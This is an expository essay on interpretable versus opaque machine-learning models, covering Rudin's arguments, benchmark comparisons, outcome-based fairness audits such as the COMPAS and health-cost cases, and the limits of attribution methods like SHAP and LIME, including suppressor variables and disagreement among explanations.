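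In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

The Florida rules also treat young men differently from young women. Everyone can see this and argue about it, which is an advantage over a secret formula, but seeing it doesn't make it fair. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* that people can scrutinise every part of a model and still judge it unfair.

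### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that an interpretable model has to be less accurate. Her argument applies mainly to tables of meaningful features, such as age or income. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, which is easier with a readable model.

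Some later comparisons support this. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables of data, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. However, readable models differ a lot from one another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, short equations found by symbolic regression and additive models built from boosted trees clearly beat plain linear models. For yes-or-no outcomes, the boosted additive models had only a slight lead, and the best choice varied by dataset. Methods that aim for especially compact models took much longer to train.

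Additive models add up the effects of single features and sometimes pairs of features, so they can miss patterns that depend on many features at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy on data dominated by such patterns but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables, so they can make predictions for a new table without the usual training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a standard benchmark, TabArena, whose creators selected its 51 datasets from 1,053. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026, tabular foundation models and automated systems that tune and combine other models held all of the top ten places. In credit, one of Rudin's main examples,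 *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 predicted default better than CatBoost, an older opaque model and the strongest conventional method, on 13 of 14 datasets.

Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* (2026), a smaller comparison of 13 models on 19 datasets, includes one readable model, logistic regression. It scored 554 Elo points, slightly more than the 527 of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program and one of the opaque models Rudin had in mind. Both scored far below the new foundation models, the best of which reached 1,503. Elo ratings count wins and not margins. A lead of 400 points usually means about ten wins for every loss, whether the winner is ahead by five percentage points or by a twentieth of one. The benchmark included no additive model, which might have done better than logistic regression.

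Rudin proposed two laws. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes uses if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Even if foundation models are now accurate enough to be exempt from the ban, the reporting rule would show how much accuracy a lender or hospital gives up by choosing a model that people can read.

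Readable models are harder to build for images than for tables. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), contrast deep learning's enormous progress on images and text with its unclear advantage on tables. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision, but describes a partly readable alternative. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a bird's head with a sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can follow the final sum, but can't easily read how the deep network calculates each similarity. Moshkovitz and colleagues noted that large language models have no known readable form.

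### Correlated features

A person can follow a model's arithmetic and still misunderstand the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used a linear model of New York apartment prices that gave the total number of rooms a negative weight. The weight is negative because the total is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which have their own weights, but a reader could take this to mean that extra rooms make an apartment cheaper. Caruana and colleagues likewise warn that some of their graphs would change if they added or removed a correlated feature.

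In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. They cite proofs that a linear model can give weight to a feature unrelated to the outcome. For this reason, they consider the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading.

Rudin's claim survives this objection because it concerns what the model computes. The apartment model does subtract money for each room, so a buyer can rely on the weight to explain how the model reached a price. The buyer's only mistake would be to treat the weight as a fact about apartments. Haufe and colleagues also grant that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate. But a reader may need knowledge that the model doesn't contain. In the pneumonia case, the asthma graph described the model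 exactly, and only someone who knew about intensive care could see why the model was dangerous.

### Whether readers notice mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a readable model helps ordinary people use its predictions well. In four experiments, 3,800 participants recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's weights, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

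People who saw a two-feature model and its weights were better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely on typical apartments, although most people would have done better by simply accepting them.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels, but not in a third, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the strange layout, so in a fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights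 again made people worse at correcting the price if they had not been warned, but made no significant difference if they had.

These results count against the idea that showing people a model's workings automatically helps them catch its errors. They count less against the pneumonia researchers' use of readable rules, because those researchers were specialists inspecting a model before anyone relied on it, whereas the participants were laypeople judging one apartment at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues inspected their own model much as the specialists had. They saw from the bathroom weight where it would fail, designed the strange apartment to trigger that failure, and say that this would have been harder with a black box.

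To test Rudin's recommendation more directly, researchers could plant faults like the asthma rule in two equally accurate models, one readable and one opaque. They would give some doctors the readable model and others the opaque one with post hoc explanations, then count the faults each group found in the same amount of time. If the groups did equally well, hospitals would have less reason to choose a readable model over a more accurate opaque one.

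## The case for testing outcomes instead

A hospital choosing between a readable model and a more accurate opaque one could compare how patients fare under each, without considering how either model works. Some philosophers and medical researchers think people should usually test outcomes this way instead of asking for explanations.

Maya Krishnan makes the most general argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She objects that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical method provides what people are asking for. Her second objection, which doesn't depend on the first, is that people usually want interpretable models for a further purpose, such as getting decisions that are justified or don't discriminate. Interpretation is one possible way to get such decisions, and people who treat its absence as the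 problem overlook the other ways.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, goes through the purposes that Krishnan considers. For justification, Krishnan relies on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Just as someone can trust a good thermometer without knowing how it works, a doctor could trust a model with a good enough record. To prevent discrimination, she recommends examining a system's outcomes and its training data. She also asks how a doctor should combine a model's diagnosis with a colleague's. It helps to know whether the two rely on the same signs, because agreement is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Krishnan thinks people can find this out by studying the training data and testing which features the model responds to, without following its calculation.

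Krishnan's suggestion to test which features a model responds to is roughly what LIME does, so she is recommending a kind of explanation in the broad sense of the word. She rejects only the idea that somebody has to follow the model's steps. Those steps may not amount to a reason. Pedeferri's summary of *Against Interpretability* (2021) compares describing them to explaining why a person chose an answer by describing how their neurons fired. Krishnan also accepts that scientists looking for causes may need interpretability, and that the public may refuse to accept some systems without it.

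Buijsman largely accepts her point about discrimination, but thinks a good overall record is too little evidence about an individual case. Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients, and a doctor meets one with an unusual combination of symptoms. Software can flag this patient as unlike the training data, but it can't show whether the model handled those symptoms sensibly, whereas the model's reasons might. Buijsman suspects that whether people catch more mistakes by looking at these reasons is partly an empirical question.

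Two other arguments that Buijsman discusses are weaker. Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that this person could program those considerations into an ordinary rule-based system instead. But people can tell a good driver from a bad one without being able to write down rules for driving. Durán and Jongsma argue that an explanation tool needs another tool to show that it is reliable, and so on without end. Buijsman replies that some explanations don't need another tool. For example, anyone can check a counterfactual explanation by changing the input and running the model again.

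### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of prescribing lithium they were still uncertain why it steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain, and are right to do so because trials have shown that the treatments work. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false.

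London would treat a model much like a drug. Regulators would approve it for particular tasks after trials had compared it with current care, and would discourage other uses. He applies this approach to the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. He thinks the case shows why it is important to know which questions a dataset can answer, not that models must be interpretable.

This is a fair reading of the case, but somebody still has to notice that records of patients who received the usual care can't show who needs it. If nobody does, a trial will reveal the problem only after the model has sent asthmatics home. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that explanations can help developers discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial. They argue that hospitals don't have to choose between trials and explanations.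 Trials are also slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors later treat.

Buijsman doubts the comparison with drugs. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still justify prescribing it by pointing out that it has helped people with similar symptoms. A diagnostic model takes over part of the doctor's decision, so it should be compared with the doctor rather than the drug. London could answer that the use of a well-tested model can be justified in the same way, because it has worked in similar cases. This would not settle whether a particular patient's case is similar enough.

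In 2021 the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues also argued against requiring explanations in health care, and recommended rigorous validation instead. According to Cinà and colleagues, they argued that explanations can help in studying a model's general behaviour but not in judging a single prediction, because users often can't tell whether an explanation of one case makes sense and fall back on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model responded to the kidney's shape or to some accidental feature of that part of the image. Cinà and colleagues think this problem applies mainly to images. If an explanation of a prediction from health records highlights a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what that means and can compare it with other test results.

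Ghassemi sees a use for explanations in audits, where specialists look for a model's flaws and biases. But she worries that explanations make doctors overconfident, and she cited the apartment-price experiments as evidence in a 2020 talk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report *Trust and accuracy*. She would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

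How much a missing explanation matters may depend on whether a person or the system makes the final decision. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

### The standard that people meet

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to a standard of transparency that people don't meet. Judges can't show how their brains reach a decision, and people who give reasons for their decisions are often wrong about why they made them. Zerilli and colleagues cite research suggesting that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors. They also cite a 1978 experiment in which people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone push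 in if that person gave a reason, even when the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

They still support a right to explanation. They think a system should give the kind of reasons that people give, such as how heavily each factor counted, but that regulators shouldn't insist on seeing its internals. For high-stakes decisions, they want regular performance checks, whether a person or a machine decides. They would also accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

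Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from opaque AI. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If a judge and a model can both have hidden biases, perhaps we should ask for more transparency from both. A court can also replace or redesign a model but not a judge's brain, so it may be reasonable to ask for more transparency from the model, where it is easier to get. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

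### COMPAS

The best-known discovery of bias in an algorithm came from comparing outcomes. Angwin and her colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica found the bias without seeing how COMPAS calculated its scores. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, told them roughly which factors the formula includes but kept the calculation secret, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*.

The journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and looked up who had been charged with new crimes over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that someone would reoffend. The predictions were not very good. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that 61% of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely reoffenders were arrested again, and only 20%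 of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so.

Overall accuracy was almost the same for both races. SADO, Michigan's public defender office for appeals, reports it as 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. But the errors went in opposite directions. ProPublica's results, which Downey, in *Predicting Crime*, discusses, include these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
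|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Rudin's objection to ProPublica's linear model of the scores does not affect this table, which needs only scores and records. However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders in those records, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly changed the first two rows, because each is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend or only from people who did.

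Northpointe disputed the analysis, complaining in part that ProPublica had inflated the false alarms by grouping medium scores with high ones. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that the racial gap in false alarms was even starker with Northpointe's preferred cut-off. It also claimed that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. The last row of the table contradicts this. ProPublica had relied on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a score changes the odds of reoffending, but the two groups had different odds to begin with.

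The last row is also the best defence of COMPAS. A medium or high score meant much the same thing for both groups, so it would not have systematically misled a judge against Black defendants if the judge did not know their race.

### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Two papers proved in 2016 that even a better tool generally could not have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* covers yes-or-no predictions like those in the table. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves a similar result for scores that state a probability.

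Imagine two groups of 100 defendants. In group A 50 will reoffend, and in group B 20 will. A tool flags people as high-risk, and its designers make sure that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but won't reoffend | 10 | 4 |
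| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If the designers raise the false-alarm rate in group B to 20%, the tool will flag 16 people there who won't reoffend. Only 16 of the 32 flags in group B will then be correct, or 50%, compared with 80% in group A.

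The conflict follows from a formula. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend (its base rate), *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders missed. The tool correctly flags a fraction *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false ones, and these all fall on the 1 − *p* who won't reoffend. So

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

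If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too. A useful tool can avoid this only if its predictions are perfect, which makes every false-alarm rate zero, or if the base rates are equal. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some disparity was unavoidable, although not necessarily one as large as COMPAS produced.

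Equal false-alarm rates amount to equal opportunity if the people who won't reoffend are the ones who deserve release. People who think wrongful detention is the worst error will want those rates to match, while those who mainly want judges to be able to rely on a score will want a given score to indicate the same risk of reoffending for everyone.

A test can measure how far a tool departs from each standard, and an explanation can show which inputs produced the scores. Neither can determine which departure matters most, because that depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly, how bad it is to release someone who goes on to commit a crime, and who should bear the risk of each. These are moral and political questions that even a complete understanding of the tool would not settle.

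### Health costs and health needs

American health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. They used medical records to compare the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score, and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

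The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

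The software predicted costs about equally well for both races. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs, the outcome the software was designed to predict, would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they measured illness instead. Tests of COMPAS may have the same problem, because ProPublica's records show arrests, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the records overstate how often Black defendants reoffend, and no test that uses those records can correct for it.

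Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the two sides then tried a new target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The researchers didn't have to explain the model's calculations to find or reduce this bias, but they did have to work out why the gap arose. Missing records or a badly fitted model could also have produced such a gap, and each would have needed a different repair. They found the cause by considering what the software was predicting and how American health care treats Black patients. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that people often need this kind of explanation, which concerns society as well as the model. A feature attribution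 might correctly show that a patient's low past costs reduced the risk score, but to see the problem, a reader would also have to know that low costs can be a sign of unmet need.

### What outcome tests miss

Obermeyer and colleagues thought to compare races and measure illness, but tests cover only the cases, groups and outcomes that somebody has thought of. This is the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. An auditor can respond by testing more groups, such as older Black women, but the groups soon become very small. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that many apparent violations in small groups are noise. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, flags a disparity when one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants and treats everyone alike. A group of 20 will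 still fail the rule about 13% of the time, when seven or fewer happen to be approved by chance.

Auditors also need data they may not have. US law generally forbids lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. A test of equal opportunity requires knowing whether the people a lender refused would have repaid, which the lender never finds out. Explaining the model requires neither kind of data, although checking whether a feature is a proxy for race does require data on race.

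Even a reliable measurement of a gap does not show what caused it. Ferrara gives the example of a model whose results differ by gender because it relies on education, which may be a legitimate reason. A model can also treat people differently without producing a gap. A lender's model could penalise women for career breaks but favour them for something else, so that it approved men and women at the same rate. A woman with a career break who lacked the compensating advantage would still be at a disadvantage, and comparing approval rates would not reveal it.

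Krishnan can answer that auditors should run better tests, such as submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a career break. This would expose the penalty, but only once somebody suspected it. The value of adding explanations therefore depends largely on how often they raise suspicions that auditors would not otherwise have had. Researchers could investigate this by collecting cases of biased systems in real use and recording what first alerted people to each one. COMPAS and the health software would both count in favour of outcome testing. These cases would not include biases that nobody has noticed, so researchers would also need trials with deliberately planted biases.

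## The case that current methods answer no defined question

An explanation can raise a useful suspicion only if people know what a high feature score means. Haufe and colleagues argue that for most current methods nobody has settled this, because researchers design an algorithm first and look for purposes afterwards. Without a definition of what the scores should mean, nobody can tell whether an explanation is correct. LIME's creators, for instance, never defined which features it should highlight. LIME does try to find a weighted sum that matches the classifier close to one case, but a good match doesn't tell a doctor or a lender what to conclude from the weights.

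### Features that help without being informative

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard, the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if it gives a feature a score other than zero only when the feature has a statistical association with the target, the thing the model predicts:

$$e_j\neq 0\;\Rightarrow\;X_j\not\perp Y$$

Here *e*ⱼ is the score of feature *X*ⱼ, and *Y* is the target. The right-hand side means that knowing *X*ⱼ by itself changes what to expect of *Y*.

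Many methods fall short because of suppressor variables, which help a model cancel noise but have no association with the target themselves. In Haufe and colleagues' simplest example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y. Y could be the true temperature, X₂ the amount by which a faulty thermometer reads too low that day, and X₁ the reading. The best model adds the error back to the reading, X₁ + X₂, and recovers the temperature exactly, even though the error alone gives no information about the temperature.

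If all three are measured as distances from their averages, each has a mean of zero. On a day when Y = 1 and X₂ = 0.4, the reading is 0.6. The shortcut for linear models multiplies each feature's weight by its distance from the average, so SHAP gives 0.6 to the reading and 0.4 to the error. The scores correctly add up to 1, but 40% of the credit goes to a feature that carries no information about Y. Looking only at the highest scores doesn't help, because the error can get the larger score. If the error is 3 on another day with the same temperature, the reading is −2, and SHAP gives 3 to the error and −2 to the reading.

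Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the risk depends on how far someone is above it. A reading of 140 is then 20 points too high for a 40-year-old but only 10 points too high for a 60-year-old. A good model has to subtract more for the older patient, so an explanation will show that being 60 lowered the patient's risk. A doctor could easily take this to mean that the disease is rarer among older people, when it is equally common at every age.

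### Which methods credit suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out mathematically how popular methods treat a noisier version of the thermometer problem. These methods all gave the suppressor some importance:

| Method | Why the suppressor matters |
|---|---|
| Gradients and saliency maps | In a linear model they equal the weights, and the suppressor has a weight |
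| LIME | It fits a weighted sum with roughly the same weights |
| SHAP | The suppressor changes the expected output |
| Integrated gradients, which add up gradients on the way from a reference input to the real one | Every gradient on the way includes the suppressor's weight |
| Counterfactual explanations | The smallest change that alters the decision changes the suppressor too |
| Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values | Shuffling the suppressor makes predictions worse |
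| Partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies | The output varies with the suppressor |

Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a neural network. A few less familiar methods gave the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them account for how the features vary together in the training data.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) confirmed much of this experimentally. They generated 64-pixel images in which they knew which pixels differed between two classes. The left side contained the signal. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, covered part of the signal and also appeared alone in the upper right corner, so a model could use that corner to subtract the pattern from the signal. They trained linear classifiers on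 100 such datasets and used AUC to measure how well each method's scores separated the signal pixels from the rest. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP did moderately well, and the best methods that used the training data came close to 1.

Developers often test an explanation by deleting the features it marks as important, and call it faithful if the model's accuracy falls. If they delete the thermometer's error, the model has only the reading and predicts 0.6 instead of 1, so an explanation that marks the error as important passes the test. Accuracy also falls if they retrain the model after the deletion, because no model can recover the temperature as well from the reading alone. The test shows that the model's accuracy depends on the error, but not whether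 the error carries information about the temperature or only corrects the reading.

Linear models have the same problem, even though they are easy to read. Suppose X₁ is a customer's spending on food, X₂ is their spending on drinks, and Y is the bill. The best model is again X₁ + X₂, but now both features are informative. A method that uses only the formula and the input must give the same scores in the restaurant example as in the thermometer example. To distinguish the two, it needs information about how the features and the target vary together.

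### What this means for each purpose

Haufe and colleagues consider the statistical association property necessary for all the usual purposes of explanation. In a fairness audit, a high score for a protected attribute does not necessarily mean that the model treats a group worse. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes but whose chemical marker has a different normal level in each. A model that corrects for this difference will give weight to sex. If an auditor removes sex from the model, people of the sex with the higher normal level will get more false alarms.

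Someone looking for bias in training data faces a similar ambiguity. An image classifier may depend on background brightness because photographs of one class happen to be brighter, which is a flaw in the data. Or it may use the background to correct for the lighting, which is useful. The scores don't distinguish the first case, a spurious correlation, from the second, where the background is a suppressor.

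An expert verifying a model may reject a good one after seeing that it relies on something irrelevant to the disease. Scientists may instead draw false conclusions about the disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. An explanation may highlight both regions, and a researcher could conclude that the second plays a part in epilepsy. A counterfactual explanation can also recommend changing a suppressor, which would change the prediction but not the patient's condition.

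These arguments describe what could go wrong, and it is unclear how often it does. Haufe and colleagues believe suppressors are widespread, but Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. Researchers could find out by testing whether the features that SHAP ranks highest in models already in use are associated with the target. If nearly all of them are, suppressors are a minor problem. The same check can help with a single explanation. When LIME highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup messages, a count confirmed that the word predicted the label.

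### True to the model or true to the data

The best reply to Haufe and colleagues is that attribution describes the model, not the world. The thermometer model does add X₂, so an account of what the function depends on should include it.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that both kinds of description are legitimate. They compare the two versions of Shapley values that gave different credit to the postcode in the income-only model. The interventional version, which they call "true to the model", treats features as independent and gives no credit to a feature that the function ignores. The observational version, which they call "true to the data", infers the unknown features from the known ones. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without giving it people's body mass index. The observational version still credited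 body mass index, because it correlates with features the model did use. This could help an auditor find proxies for a protected attribute that a lender has removed.

They tested the two versions on different tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was inevitable because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. The result shows that the scores describe the model, but not that applicants could use them, since nobody can change their age to the average.

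The other task was to find genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes but simulated the response from 40 of them, so they knew which genes the rankings should find. The observational ranking found more of the 40. The model used only some genes from each correlated group, and the observational ranking also gave credit to the others. A training method that keeps more of the correlated genes had a similar effect, so a scientist can also address this by changing the model.

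However, being "true to the data" in this sense doesn't satisfy Haufe and colleagues either. Suppose the temperature and the thermometer's error both follow normal distributions with the same spread. From a reading of 0.6 alone, the best guess of the temperature is 0.3. From the error alone it is 0, and from both it is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives:

- Reading: ½ × (0.3 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.65
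- Error: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35

The error still gets 0.35, because it is very informative about the temperature once the reading is known. Giving it credit for this is reasonable, and that exposes a weakness in the proposed standard. A disease might strike everyone who carries exactly one of two gene variants, and no one else. If half the population carries each variant, independently of the other, then half of the carriers of either variant fall ill, and so do half of the non-carriers. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so a method with the statistical association property would have to score both at zero, although together they determine who falls ill. Wilming, Budding and colleagues concede that such combinations can be informative and that their definition needs more work to handle them.

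The "true to the model" reply also has a weakness, because it treats X₂ as something that can change while X₁ stays the same. In reality, if the thermometer's error grows by 0.1, the reading drops by 0.1 and the output doesn't change. A programmer who wants to know which inputs the software needs should count X₂, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model's predictions vary with X₂ should not. Both may ask whether the model "uses" X₂, and no single score is right for both. The 2023 paper *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* proposes splitting the Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to the dependence between features.

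SHAP also does not always reliably show what happens inside a complicated model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's rankings of features inside a neural network with their measured effects, and finds that the two diverge. SHAP located an inserted sentiment signal fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79, but did hardly better than guessing when the signal had been deleted (0.52 and 0.51).

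### Why methods disagree

If the methods answer slightly different questions, their answers should often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

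Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods were almost uncorrelated pixel by pixel (0.001).

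Methods can disagree even about the simplest model. Take the credit score from earlier, 20 + (income in thousands of pounds) − 5 × (missed payments), and the applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed four payments:

| Method | Income | Missed payments | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −5 | How much does one more unit change the score? |
| Gradient × input | +30 | −20 | How much does this term add to the score? |
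| SHAP | −10 | −15 | How far does this feature move the applicant from the average score? |

Income ranks higher in one row and lower in the other two, and its sign also changes. All six numbers are correct. In a linear model, integrated gradients with a reference input of zero give the same scores as gradient × input. Krishna and colleagues found that those two methods consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with the plain gradient.

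Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many conflicts between explanations to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what the input should be compared with. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They want researchers to report these choices, and they provide a ten-item checklist for doing so.

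Practitioners have little to guide them when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, mostly users of explanation methods, pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants chose the SHAP method in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, often because they preferred its theory or thought it suited tabular data. The study's findings on everyday work come from only 14 people, of whom seven resolved disagreements by a personal rule of thumb and five had no way of resolving them.

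In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the disagreement by dividing the data into regions where the methods agree. Suppose a model's output includes the term 3 × X₁ × X₂, and X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Averaged over both values of X₂, the effect of X₁ is zero, so one method gives X₁ no credit while another gives it the full amount. Among cases where X₂ = 1, the term is 3 × X₁ and the methods agree. A similar split would help with the blood pressure example, because age would get no credit if a 60-year-old were compared only with other 60-year-olds.

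*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more direct approach by training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods can agree and all be wrong. For example, gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to the thermometer's error.

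### Methods and benchmarks with known answers

One remedy for suppressors, called Pattern, is to score each feature by how much it varies with the model's output in the training data. In the thermometer example, the output is the temperature. The reading varies with the temperature but the error doesn't, so the error gets a score of zero. Pattern works for linear models.

Gjølbye and colleagues extended it to complicated models with PatternLocal. PatternLocal first fits a weighted sum around one case, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that sum across nearby training examples. The explanation stays tied to the model because the weighted sum approximates the model's output rather than the true labels.

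To test whether such a method works, researchers need data for which they know the right answer. One benchmark, XAI-TRIS, hides Tetris shapes in noisy images, and only the pixels of the shapes differ between classes. According to *EXACT* (2024), which presents a platform for such tests, smoothing the noise makes background pixels correlate with pixels in the shape, which turns those background pixels into suppressors.

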